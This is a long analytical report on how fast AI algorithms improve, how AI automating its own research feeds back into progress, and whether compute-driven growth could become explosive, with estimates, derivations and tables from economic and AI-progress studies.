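Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. Developers design models that do less arithmetic per token, choose better training data, and train small models to imitate large ones (distillation). Estimates of the yearly improvement range from no gain to 50×, largely because some researchers measure the computation needed to train a model of a given quality, others the price of running one, and others the cost of finishing a task with the best model available.

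### Training a model of fixed quality

The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which drew on hundreds of models and found that the computation needed to train a model to a given quality halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.8× a year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give a simpler series in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In their series, better algorithms have cut the computation needed to train a model to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5× a year.

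Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a higher figure. They used scores on 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI) to place 179 models on one scale of capability, and assumed that capability depends on training computation, F, as follows:

capability = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain from more computation and b is the quality of the algorithms. The yearly gain follows in three steps.

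1. Models that one developer trained with the same methods at different sizes share the same b, so the differences between them reveal k. Three families of Meta's Llama models give an average k of 0.168.
2. With k known, each leading model's capability and training computation give its b, which rose by 0.297 a year.
3. If b rises by 0.297, ln F can fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168 = 1.77 with no loss of capability. The computation needed therefore falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year.

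The possible range is 1× to 50×, mostly because k is so uncertain. Using only the Llama 2 models gives 4× a year, and using only the Llama 3.1 models gives 20×, which Ho and colleagues themselves distrust. The older study also covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, while benchmark scores also reflect later stages, in which models learn to reason step by step. Some of the gain from those later stages only shifts computation from training to use, since reasoning models need much more computation every time they run.

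More efficient training affects the number of AI researchers indirectly. It frees chips for other work, and a model that needs less training is often smaller, so it takes less computation to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses the rule of thumb that the computation for running a model grows as the square root of the computation for training it. If gains from algorithms followed the same rule, a 6× gain in training efficiency would reduce the computation needed to run a model by a factor of about 2.4, and a 2.8× gain would reduce it by a factor of about 1.7.

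### Running a model of fixed quality

The formula for effective AI researchers depends on how much work of a given quality each chip can do, so the cost of running a model is the directly relevant measure. Outsiders can see only prices, not costs. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of matching a given benchmark score was falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the score.

Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 5× to 10× a year. They priced all the tokens a model used on a benchmark, which matters because newer models generate more tokens. Their data also include many more models and start in April 2024, after the technology's earliest and possibly steepest price cuts.

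Prices fall because of better algorithms, cheaper chips and stronger competition. To separate these effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open models. Anyone can run these, so providers have little room for a mark-up. Among the best-value open models, the price of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, fell 4.6× a year. Dividing by the gain from cheaper chips leaves about 3.2× a year from better algorithms, and a mathematics benchmark gives almost the same figure.

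The original calculation treats a 30% yearly improvement in chips' performance per dollar as a 30% fall in cost, so it uses a factor of 1.43 instead of 1.3. Correcting this small error gives an algorithmic gain of 3.5× a year, and using Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49 gives 3.1×. A central estimate of 3× a year, or a continuous rate of 1.10, is still reasonable with either figure, but the 90% interval runs from 1.5× to 6.8×. The GPQA data show no algorithmic gain if we count all open models instead of only the best-value ones.

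The price also fell 31× a year for the highest scores but only 1.7× for the lowest. The price of running a model of a given quality may therefore fall quickly when that quality is new and slowly afterwards. If so, a forecaster can't apply a rate of 3× a year indefinitely to an AI researcher of fixed quality.

Zhu estimated from 21,024 posted prices that the market-wide price of a given level of AI capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, a continuous rate of 0.51. Other analyses of the same data give rates from 0.34 to 0.89. Prices of existing models fell by only 7% a year. Nearly all the decline came from developers releasing more capable models at prices similar to those of the old ones. Subtracting 0.26 for better chips leaves about 0.25 a year for algorithms and competition together.

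Zhu's rate is lower than Gundlach and colleagues' partly because it averages over the whole market instead of following the best value. For the cheapest model above a high threshold of capability, Zhu's data give a rate of 0.84 a year. The two estimates also cover different periods, and Zhu found no fall in prices from January to July 2026. Chip rents rose that year, so there may have been some algorithmic progress even though prices were flat.

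Both approaches define quality by benchmark scores, which rise without real improvement if the answers leak into a model's training data. Zhu's audit found signs of such leaks in six of the nine benchmarks it could test. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged but cut the estimated rate from 0.75 to 0.35 under one of the methods.

### Using the best model

The cost of reaching a given quality is falling, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark has risen by 3× to 18× a year. If the price of a token falls tenfold but a slightly better answer takes a hundred times as many tokens, the cost of the best answer rises tenfold. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on a set of puzzles in late 2024. Progress on GPQA Diamond was only about half as fast with cost held constant as it was with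 cost allowed to rise.

| What researchers measured | Source | Gain a year | Continuous rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to a fixed quality, 2012–2023 | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8× | 1.04 |
| Training to a fixed capability | Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1.8 |
| Running the best-value open models, without chip gains | Gundlach and colleagues | 3× | 1.10 |
| Running models across the whole market, without chip gains | Zhu | 1.3× | 0.25 |
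| Running the best model | Gundlach and colleagues | Cost rises 3× to 18× | −1.1 to −2.9 |

The last row describes how developers choose to use their gains. A laboratory that always uses the best model could have fewer AI researchers each year on the same chips, though each would be more capable. The two rows above the last give the range for researchers of constant quality, and Tadepalli's central rate of 0.92 lies within that range.

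Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task at constant quality but could not establish that it had fallen. The test was weak because it relied on counts of tokens per task from a single measurement in mid-2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models in the data Emberson and Roodman (2026) used to estimate a fall of about 13× a year.

### Do the gains depend on growing compute?

All of these estimates come from years in which compute grew very fast. A different team under the same lead author tried to find out whether that mattered in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). They trained small models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same quality. Most improvements saved less than half the computation, and all the improvements they tested together reduced the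 computation needed by less than a factor of ten.

Gundlach and colleagues also compared whole designs at different sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced the older LSTM after 2017. It needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a low quality target and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to 2023 training runs gives an advantage of about 350-fold. A later rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of its training data gave another 3.7-fold gain, again mainly at large scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain the team could reconstruct.

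If that is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a stream of new ideas came from two old ones, which became more valuable as developers trained larger models. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. They add that developers may never discover some ideas without large training runs, because those ideas look unimpressive in small ones.

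However, *Algorithmic progress in language models* looked for the same pattern in historical data and found it negligible. The newer experiments are more direct evidence, but they extrapolate from models of at most 29 million parameters to vastly larger training runs. They also stop at 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large models but suggest a different reason. Developers were buying more chips every year, so they looked for ideas that would benefit from more chips. If compute stopped growing, developers would have a reason to look for ideas that work at a fixed size, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues also describe the opposite extreme, in which better algorithms add nothing until developers have enough compute to use them. No one can yet test which is closer to the truth, because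 leading developers have never had to work with constant compute.

This problem probably affects the number of AI researchers of a fixed quality less than it affects the quality of the best model, because developers can distil a large model they already have, or improve the software that runs it, without training anything larger.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Developers still have to test their ideas, usually by training models. Epoch AI estimated that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training of models it released. The rest went to experiments and other training.

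Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily researchers' work can replace this compute. They measured this with an elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and research compute, whereas the elasticity in Tadepalli's model is between tasks. If σ is zero, a laboratory with a hundred times as many AI researchers but the same chips for experiments makes discoveries no faster. If σ is well above one, extra researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing experiments more carefully and learning more from each.

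Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the first, labour and compute are strong substitutes. The second accounts for experiments near the frontier getting larger as the leading models do, and in it σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is about zero. The versions differ in whether they assume that a useful experiment must be nearly as large as the model it is meant to improve. The data on research compute and wages are thin, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Tadepalli's simulations can't show which assumption is right, because they leave out shortages of compute for experiments and training.

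Even if σ were zero, algorithmic progress would continue after spending on chips levelled off. Chips would still improve by roughly 30% a year, so developers could run about 30% more experiments of a given size each year.

### When AI researchers improve their own algorithms

AI researchers can work on algorithms, and better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. Whether this software feedback loop speeds up depends on the return to research, r, the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

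Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If r is 1, doubling cumulative effort doubles efficiency, and so doubles the number of AI researchers. The next doubling of effort then takes as long as the last, so growth is exponential. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. If r is 0.7, each takes 23% longer, and growth slows.

In the idea production function, r is λ ÷ β. On a steady path, it also equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For the whole US economy, r is only about 0.3. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1 for AI algorithms, because algorithmic efficiency has grown about 3× a year, as have staff at the leading laboratories and the compute for their experiments. This estimate is sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress. It would be about 0.7 with the 2.1× a year that Gundlach and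 colleagues reconstructed for 2012–2023, and 1.6 with Ho and colleagues' 6×.

### Is the loop strong enough today?

People still do much of the research, so a return of 1 is not enough for growth to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add the links between better algorithms and more research. They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index.

1. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by e, or 2.72, raises a model's score by about 6.5 points.
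2. Each extra point raises research effort by some percentage, x.
3. With r at 1, progress sustains itself if 6.5 × x is greater than 1, so x must be at least 15%.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Evidence from around that time did not show that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% a point, well short of the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required research output to rise about twelvefold over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

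They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also applies only to engineering, which is one part of research. If salaries make up a third of research spending, as one estimate for training costs suggests, a fourfold gain in labour raises total research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% a point.

Other evidence suggests a stronger loop. The latest of the 16 points have probably added more than the early ones, which the average hides. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The return to research may also be higher than 1. If it were 1.6, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 9% per point, almost exactly the level that the engineers' reports imply.

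In a later note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

A more direct test suggests that AI systems soon run out of easy improvements. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster, and METR estimates that each further 1% takes people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found some gains cheaply, but progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. The test covered one small task, and the published progress curve comes from a single run.

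*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that can pick only the apples on the low branches. More robots pick those apples sooner, but only a better model can reach the higher ones.

Progress could also speed up briefly and then stall if AI improves only some of the algorithms a model depends on and the others come to use most of its compute.

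### Three rates to carry forward

Tadepalli's 0.92 a year remains a fair estimate for algorithms while spending on chips is still growing quickly. The three rates below apply after spending levels off, when chips improve by 30% a year. They describe how much more work of fixed quality each unit of computation would yield.

| Case | Continuous rate | Gain a year | Time to double | Gain in ten years |
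|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: experiments limit progress | 0.26 | 1.3× | 2.6 years | 14-fold |
| Middle: AI makes up part of the loss | 0.60 | 1.8× | 14 months | 400-fold |
| High: today's pace continues | 1.10 | 3× | 8 months | 59,000-fold |

In the low case, AI researchers can't replace experiments, so research effort grows only as fast as the compute for experiments. With r at 1, algorithms eventually improve at the same rate, 0.26. The slowdown would take a few years. If λ is also 1, an improvement rate of 1.10 would fall to about 0.63 after one year and 0.40 after three. Zhu's prices, with chip gains removed, already imply a rate this low.

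The middle case takes the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's engineers at face value. At 9% a point against the 15% needed, each 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further 0.56% through more capable AI researchers. The growth rate of efficiency, g, is then given by g = 0.26 + 0.56 × g, so g is about 0.6. The fourfold figure is generous for today's models but may not be for models a few years from now. The calculation is too optimistic in assuming that human staff grow as fast as chips improve, and too pessimistic in leaving out the benefit of larger training runs.

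The high case assumes that AI researchers fully replace the growth in staff and chips that drove past progress, which is a lot to expect. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found a 22,000-fold gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023, while the computation used for the largest training runs grew about ten-million-fold. The high case requires more than twice that algorithmic gain in ten years of flat spending.

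If the loop passed the threshold, algorithms would improve faster each year instead of at a constant rate, until experiments, data or the remaining human tasks held them back. The evidence for late 2026 suggests that this is possible but not likely enough to plan on, and the middle rate is the best single guess.

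## Could growth driven by AI research pay for its own compute?

Successful research raises output, and a larger economy can spend more on chips, which can be used for more research. The estimates so far leave out this feedback because they take economic growth, and therefore long-run growth in compute spending, as given.

Human researchers don't create the same loop, because their salaries rise with everyone else's income. If income per person doubles, a country that spends 3% of its income on scientists still employs the same number of them, but one that spends 3% on chips can buy twice as many chips as before. Investment can expand the supply of chips, but it can't do much to expand the supply of people.

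*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) cites Kremer's 1993 account of the preceding million years, in which population grew in proportion to output and more people found more ideas. Population growth sped up for most of that time. The theoretical question about AI is whether chips could restore this feedback between output and ideas.

### The loop at a fixed share of output

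Suppose AI does all the research, people still produce all the goods, the population is constant, and compute for research gets a fixed share of output. Economists usually write output as follows:

output = A × capital^a × workers^(1−a)

Capital means all machines and buildings, and a is the share of income that goes to their owners, about one-third. The long-run growth of technology, g_A, follows in four steps.

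1. With a constant number of workers, output grows at g_A + a × the growth rate of capital. If the economy always invests the same share of its output, capital eventually grows as fast as output, so g_Y = g_A ÷ (1 − a). With a at one-third, output grows 1.5 times as fast as technology.
2. Compute spending grows as fast as output. If e is the combined gain from better chips and algorithms, research input grows at g_S = g_Y + e.
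3. On a steady path, g_A = λ × g_S ÷ β.
4. Substituting the first two equations into the third and solving for g_A gives:

g_A = (λ ÷ β) × e ÷ (1 − feedback), where feedback = λ ÷ (β × (1 − a))

With β at 3.1, λ at 1 and a at one-third, the feedback is about 0.48. An extra 1% of output buys 1% more research input, which eventually raises technology by 0.32% and output by another 0.48%. That extra output pays for more research, which adds 0.23%, and the next round adds 0.11%, and so on. Including the initial 1%, the total is 1.94%, so the loop roughly doubles the long-run effect of better chips and algorithms. If the feedback were above 1, each round would add more than the one before, and growth would accelerate without limit.

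The feedback from growth to compute spending adds little at first because each round takes years. Suppose technology initially grows 1% a year, chips improve 30% a year and algorithms don't improve. With flat spending, AI that did all the research would make about 30 years' worth of progress in its first ten years. If spending grew with output, it would make at most 36. After twenty years, the totals would be 102 with flat spending and 158 with growing spending. If AI started with only a tenth of research input, the feedback would add less than one year's worth of progress in the first decade.

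Even a mature loop wouldn't keep compute growing as fast as it has recently. In this example, output would eventually grow about 28% a year and compute production about 1.7× a year, compared with 2.5× recently. Reaching even that pace would take decades, and chips would have to keep improving 30% a year throughout.

Trammell and Korinek also give a version of the loop with a feedback of only one-third. They measure technology by output per worker, but use a ratio of λ to β that Bloom and colleagues estimated from TFP. Output per worker grows 1.5 times as fast as TFP in the long run. In that version, automating research raises long-run growth per person from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. Without population growth or some outside source of better chips, growth would still fade.

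They expect a burst of faster growth first, as companies move chips into research. If AI software were as efficient as the human brain, which may do about 10^15 operations a second, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, about as many researchers as the world has now. Because the burst comes from a one-time shift, it can happen even if the feedback is well below 1.

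### Which values would make growth explode?

For each set of assumptions, the last column of the table gives the factor by which the feedback loop multiplies the long-run effect of better chips and algorithms.

| Assumptions | Feedback | Long-run multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| β = 3.1, λ = 1, a = 1/3 | 0.48 | 1.9 |
| β = 2.4, λ = 0.75, a = 1/3 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| β = 3.1, λ = 0.5, a = 1/3 | 0.24 | 1.3 |
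| λ ÷ β = 0.6, a = 1/3 | 0.90 | 10 |
| β = 1.5, λ = 1, a = 1/3 | 1.00 | Threshold of explosion |
| β = 3.1, λ = 1, a = 0.6 | 0.81 | 5.2 |
| β = 3.1, λ = 1, a = 0.95 | 6.5 | Growth explodes |

The ratio of 0.6 comes from Ekerdt and Wu (2024), whom Trammell and Korinek cite. Ekerdt and Wu argue that average researcher ability fell as more of the population went into research, so extra researchers look less useful in the historical record than they would be at constant ability. A company could avoid this decline in ability by copying its best model. However, Bloom and colleagues partly correct for the decline by dividing research spending by salaries.

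At a ratio of 0.6, the loop is just short of exploding, and small errors in the estimate matter a lot. A ratio of 0.5 would give a multiplier of 4, and a ratio of 0.67 would put growth at the threshold. Most estimates of β for the whole economy would have to be about double the true value for growth to explode through this loop alone, but the multiplier could easily be 3 or 4 instead of 2.

Two properties of AI researchers could strengthen the feedback. Human brains can exchange information only slowly, but a developer can build a larger AI system instead of only adding separate ones, which might raise λ. A system that can consider more combinations of existing ideas might also find new ones more easily, which would lower β. However, copies of the same model may duplicate one another's work, which would lower λ, as in the row where λ is 0.5.

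The feedback also shrinks if AI can do only some research tasks. But Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show that growth can explode even if AI can't do every task. In their example, AI does half the tasks in research and half of those in producing goods. Growth then explodes if ideas raise output strongly enough, and the usual assumption that output is proportional to TFP more than meets this condition.

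That example sets β at 0.5, though. With β at 3.1 and the same degree of automation, the feedback is only 0.32. The example also assumes that each task's share of total spending stays constant however cheap the task becomes. If every task is essential instead, growth can't explode without complete automation.

Aghion and colleagues add that AI can't change how many discoveries remain to be made. It might remove the growing burden of training newcomers, but it wouldn't help if the remaining discoveries are simply harder to make.

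### If AI also produces the goods

Replacing workers with robots and AI raises a, capital's share of income. With β at 3.1 and λ at 1, the feedback exceeds 1 when capital's share exceeds about 68%. For that to happen, American workers' share would have to fall from about 60% of income now to below about 32%.

If machines can do all the work, they can build more machines, and output no longer depends on the number of workers. Trammell and Korinek find that, under almost any standard assumptions, growth would then become much faster even without automated research. Any further improvement in technology would make growth accelerate, however large β is. Trammell and Korinek are much less certain about the effect of automating research alone.

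Land, minerals and energy could still limit this growth. They account for less than 5% of income today. If that share stayed at 5%, a would be 0.95, and the feedback would still be far above 1. If producers could not find ways to use less of these resources per unit of output, the share would rise as everything else became plentiful, and growth would eventually slow again. Trammell and Korinek think growth would accelerate for a substantial period first, since people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface.

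The strongest reason to doubt that capital's share will rise so far is that automation makes products cheaper. Agriculture and manufacturing's share of GDP fell as they became more productive. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The automated share of tasks approaches 100%, but capital's share of income levels off at about a third and growth settles at 2% a year. This happens because the few tasks left to people become expensive and take most of the spending.

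They cite computing itself as a cautionary example. The fastest computers did about 10^11 times as many operations a second in 2016 as in 1943, yet economic growth did not speed up. Power plants have improved only modestly, and thermodynamics limits how much further they can improve. If a task like power generation is essential, it can hold back an economy in which everything else is nearly free.

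Economic statistics so far show no sign of an approaching growth explosion. The economist William Nordhaus (2021) looked for rising growth, a sharp rise in the share of capital devoted to information technology, and evidence that machines easily replace workers. He found none of these, and one of the economists Trammell and Korinek reports that updating the tests to 2025 doesn't change the result. But an acceleration that began in AI research might not appear in national statistics until late, so the tests are weaker evidence about the next ten years than about the past.

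Trammell and Korinek also point out that full automation doesn't require a sudden improvement in machines. If a robot that does all human work can be built, even at a very high cost, rising wages eventually make it cheaper than a worker. This argument doesn't determine when that would happen, and the timing is what matters for paying for chips in the 2030s.

### When fields of research help one another

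The loop above treats improvements in chips and algorithms as coming from outside, but AI researchers can work on those too. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several fields at once. Progress in one field increases effective research input in the others, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth explodes if these links together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

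If AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other fields, a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress reaches a singularity within six years, the point where its equations give infinite output. No real economy could reach that point, so the result means that growth speeds up until some limit missing from the model stops it.

A simplified version shows why so little automation outside software could be enough. Suppose every field draws on the same stock of AI researchers, compute gets a fixed share of output, and human effort stays constant. Then each field adds to the total feedback according to the share of its research that AI does and its return to research, λ ÷ β.

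| Field | Share AI does | Return to research | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| Chips | 5% | 5 | 0.25 |
| Rest of the economy | 5% | 0.32, times 1.5 for added capital | 0.02 |
| Total | | | 1.27 |

The total is above 1, so growth accelerates. In such a model, AI progress sustains itself almost entirely by improving software and chips, which makes each dollar of compute more productive, and only slightly by increasing economic output.

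The conclusion depends heavily on software. If the return to software research were 0.7, which is within the range of recent estimates, the total would be 0.97, just below the threshold for an explosion. If experiments needed more chips than the loop could provide, software would contribute even less.

The return of 5 for chips is also uncertain. Trammell and Korinek derive it from the record of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. They note that the estimate depends on the assumption that chip research did not benefit from advances in other industries. If it did, the return to chip research alone is lower. The record also ends before the recent slowdown in transistor improvements.

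Growth can pass the threshold and still speed up slowly. Suppose AI did a quarter of chip research and no software research, and chips initially improved 30% a year. The feedback would be 1.25, but the rate of improvement would take about 38 years to double. Software could accelerate much faster because developers can copy a better algorithm immediately, while a new generation of chips takes years to design and manufacture.

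Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. This condition is their main point of disagreement with Aghion and colleagues, in whose model the tasks still done by humans set the pace. The simulation by Davidson and colleagues starts with AI doing all software research, which AI systems in late 2026 do not do. The result therefore shows what could follow full automation of software research, but doesn't predict when that automation will happen.

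Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also covers the path to automation. It combines models of how compute improves AI, which work AI then takes over, and an economy in which ideas get harder to find. In *GATE*, investment responds to expected returns instead of staying at a fixed share of output, and expanding quickly costs extra. Users can change the assumptions in an online version and compare the results.

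Trammell and Korinek include GATE among the models that predict nearly complete automation of research within several years, followed by rapid growth. They say these models have "some speculative elements". The most speculative element is how much compute it takes to automate a given share of work. Economists have no past example to estimate this from, and it determines whether investors see a return soon enough to keep investing.

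Larger research budgets may also not speed up progress. In some growth models, equipment is the only input to research, yet growth stays constant. A company profits from an invention only until a better one replaces it, so companies invest less in research when inventions come too quickly. Aghion and colleagues construct a case in which automating one stage of research lowers the reward for human work in the next stage, and growth falls.

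Some research may need experience from the wider economy. A million virtual researchers can't learn how a new battery behaves after ten years until somebody has used it that long. If progress depends on such information, the growth of real economic activity limits it. Trammell's proposed limit on useful parallel work would have a similar effect.

### Does cheaper AI attract more spending?

The share of output spent on compute could also rise as AI gets cheaper. After DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained a strong model with about a tenth of the computation used for comparable ones, an essay from Epoch AI argued that AI companies would buy more chips, while many commentators predicted they would buy fewer.

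The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else, which measures how readily buyers switch to AI when it becomes cheaper. In the standard formula, spending on AI relative to other goods is proportional to the price of AI raised to the power of 1 − elasticity. If the price falls tenfold, relative spending rises about threefold with an elasticity of 1.5 and falls by about two-thirds with an elasticity of 0.5. With an elasticity of 1, AI's share of spending stays constant, as in the loop above.

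Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a similar point by citing the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. Epoch AI's essay cautions against the comparison because the effect varies by resource and may not hold for AI. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency lowers energy use, and cars that burn less fuel mainly save their owners money. But more efficient use of water has often increased consumption.

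The history of computers supports both sides. The inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. Computers' share of US GDP rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, which implies an elasticity above 1. The share declined after the dot-com crash, even though computing kept getting cheaper. The essay suggests that buyers had enough computing power, just as few people want a second smartphone.

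For AI, the essay's evidence is that spending on compute rose more than a thousandfold in the deep learning era while algorithms improved rapidly. This shows that better algorithms don't necessarily reduce spending, but it doesn't measure the elasticity. Spending could have risen because models learned to do new things, or because investors expected them to.

AI spending's share of output has recently grown at a continuous rate of about 0.48 a year. If falling prices were the only cause, a rough calculation gives an elasticity of 1.4 using the combined improvement in chips and algorithms, about 1.18 a year, or 1.9 using Zhu's slower fall in market prices, 0.51 a year. The true value is lower if better models attracted some of the spending. Zhu also found that prices did not fall in the first half of 2026, though spending continued to rise, so falling prices can't be the whole explanation.

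Distillation mostly makes existing abilities cheaper, while better training methods can also make the largest models more capable, which gives developers a reason to train even larger ones. Epoch AI's essay puts DeepSeek's main innovations in the second group.

The essay argues that if AI became able to do all human work, companies would have reason to spend as much on compute as they now spend on wages. It compares labour's share of US GDP, about 60%, with the share spent on all computing hardware, about 0.6% in early 2025, when the essay was written. AI investment has since risen to nearly 3% of US output, so matching labour's share would now take about a twentyfold increase instead of a hundredfold one.

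That probably overestimates what companies would spend. A company would be willing to pay up to a worker's wage for an AI system, but if many suppliers offered equivalent systems, competition would push the price down towards the cost of running them. Spending could approach the total wage bill only while chips were scarce. Even if it did so worldwide, spending that started at 1% of output and grew 70% a year would reach 60% in about eight and a half years, less than four years after passing 10%.

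## What happens to the pace of discovery when compute growth slows?

When compute growth slows, the pace of discovery moves gradually towards a new long-run level over several years. The idea production function gives the pace at each point in this transition.

1. The growth rate of g_A is λ × g_S − β × g_A, as in the earlier derivation of the required input growth.
2. A growth rate is a rate of change divided by the current size, so the left side is (dg_A/dt) ÷ g_A.
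3. Multiplying both sides by g_A gives:

dg_A/dt = g_A × (λ × g_S − β × g_A)

This is a logistic equation, the kind that describes a population filling up its habitat. New research input speeds discovery up, and past discoveries slow it down by making the next ones harder. The two effects balance when g_A equals λ × g_S ÷ β, written G below. If research input keeps growing at a constant rate and the pace starts at g_0, then after t years:

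g_A = G ÷ (1 + (G ÷ g_0 − 1) × e^(−λ × g_S × t))

The faster research input grows, the faster the pace of discovery approaches G. If research input stops growing, G is zero and the formula becomes g_A = g_0 ÷ (1 + β × g_0 × t), so the pace falls towards zero but never reaches it.

### What a burst of compute leaves behind

Suppose AI does all the research, β is 3.1, λ is 1 and technology starts out growing 1% a year. Research input grows 2.5× a year for five years, and by then technology is growing 23% a year. Then compute spending stops outgrowing the economy, and research input grows only 34% a year. Annual technology growth falls to 17% after one year, 14% after two and 11% after five, and approaches 9.4% in the long run.

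Without the burst, research input would grow 34% a year from the start, and the pace of discovery would be 3.2% after five years, 6.5% after ten and 9.2% after twenty. It would approach the same 9.4%, because the long-run pace depends only on how fast research input still grows, not on the burst.

The burst permanently raises the level of technology. At every later date, the world has 23 times as many AI researchers as it would have had without the burst. Technology eventually becomes 2.7 times as advanced as it would have been, because 23^(1/3.1) is about 2.7. That gain equals about a century of progress at 1% a year. Only 37 years' worth has arrived when the burst ends, and the rest comes later from the larger number of researchers.

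In a fuller model of an economy with human researchers, *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) also finds that raising the flow of research input changes the level of technology and the path towards it, but not its long-run growth.

A real slowdown would be more gradual than this example, because the stock of chips keeps growing faster than production for some years after production growth slows.

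### Four cases

The four cases below illustrate the equation and are not forecasts. Each assumes that AI does all the research, which is far from true today, and that algorithms don't improve.

1. Compute production keeps growing 2.5× a year, so g_S is 0.92.
2. Compute spending grows 3% a year with output, after inflation, and chips improve 30% a year, so g_S is 0.29.
3. Spending grows 3% a year and chips improve only 10% a year, so g_S is 0.12.
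4. Research input stops growing when technology is growing 5% a year.

| Pace of discovery | Start | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1% | 5.3% | 23% | 29% | 30% | 30% |
| Case 2 | 1% | 1.7% | 3.2% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 9.4% |
| Case 3 | 1% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Case 4 | 5% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 0% |

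Case 2 leaves out the feedback from faster economic growth to compute spending. Including it would raise the long-run pace to about 16% but would barely change the first ten years.

Case 3 starts slowly because the gap to the long-run rate closes at only about 12% a year. After a decade, growth would have risen from 1% to 2.2%, and an observer might conclude that AI had only doubled the pace of discovery when it was on course to quadruple it. Case 4 could lead to the opposite mistake, because discovery still runs at twice today's pace a decade after research input stops growing, even though that pace is falling the whole time.

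### Adding algorithms, duplication and people

Better algorithms raise research input on the same chips, but their rate of improvement depends partly on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that if compute growth halved, growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete would fall by 45% to 50%. Each case therefore needs its own rate of algorithmic improvement. Case 1 can use Tadepalli's 0.92 a year, and case 2 can use 0.60, the middle estimate if chips improve 30% a year. For case 3, where chips improve only 10% a year, the same calculation gives 0.22.

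In case 4, the compute for experiments doesn't grow at all. Algorithms improve at a rate of 0.60 a year at first, falling to 0.17 after ten years. Even so, the number of AI researchers rises 19-fold over the decade. The pace of discovery climbs from 5% to about 9.5% in four years, then falls to 7% by year ten.

A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guessed that if AI companies froze their compute and hiring, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve, partly because companies would learn to use what they had more effectively. The halving time calculated for case 4 also falls in that range, at two and a half years from today's rate of 0.92.

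The next table shows the long-run pace in the first three cases and the pace after ten years in case 4. In the second column of results, λ is 0.75 and β stays at 3.1, which would be appropriate if AI copies duplicate one another's work more than people do. In the last column, people and AI each do half of the research and can't take over each other's share, and human effort grows 1% a year.

| Case | AI does all research, λ = 1 | AI does all research, λ = 0.75 | People supply half, λ = 1 |
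|---|---|---|---|
| 1: compute alone | 30% | 22% | 15% |
| 1: algorithms improve at 0.92 | 59% | 44% | 30% |
| 2: compute alone | 9.4% | 7.1% | 4.9% |
| 2: algorithms improve at 0.60 | 29% | 22% | 15% |
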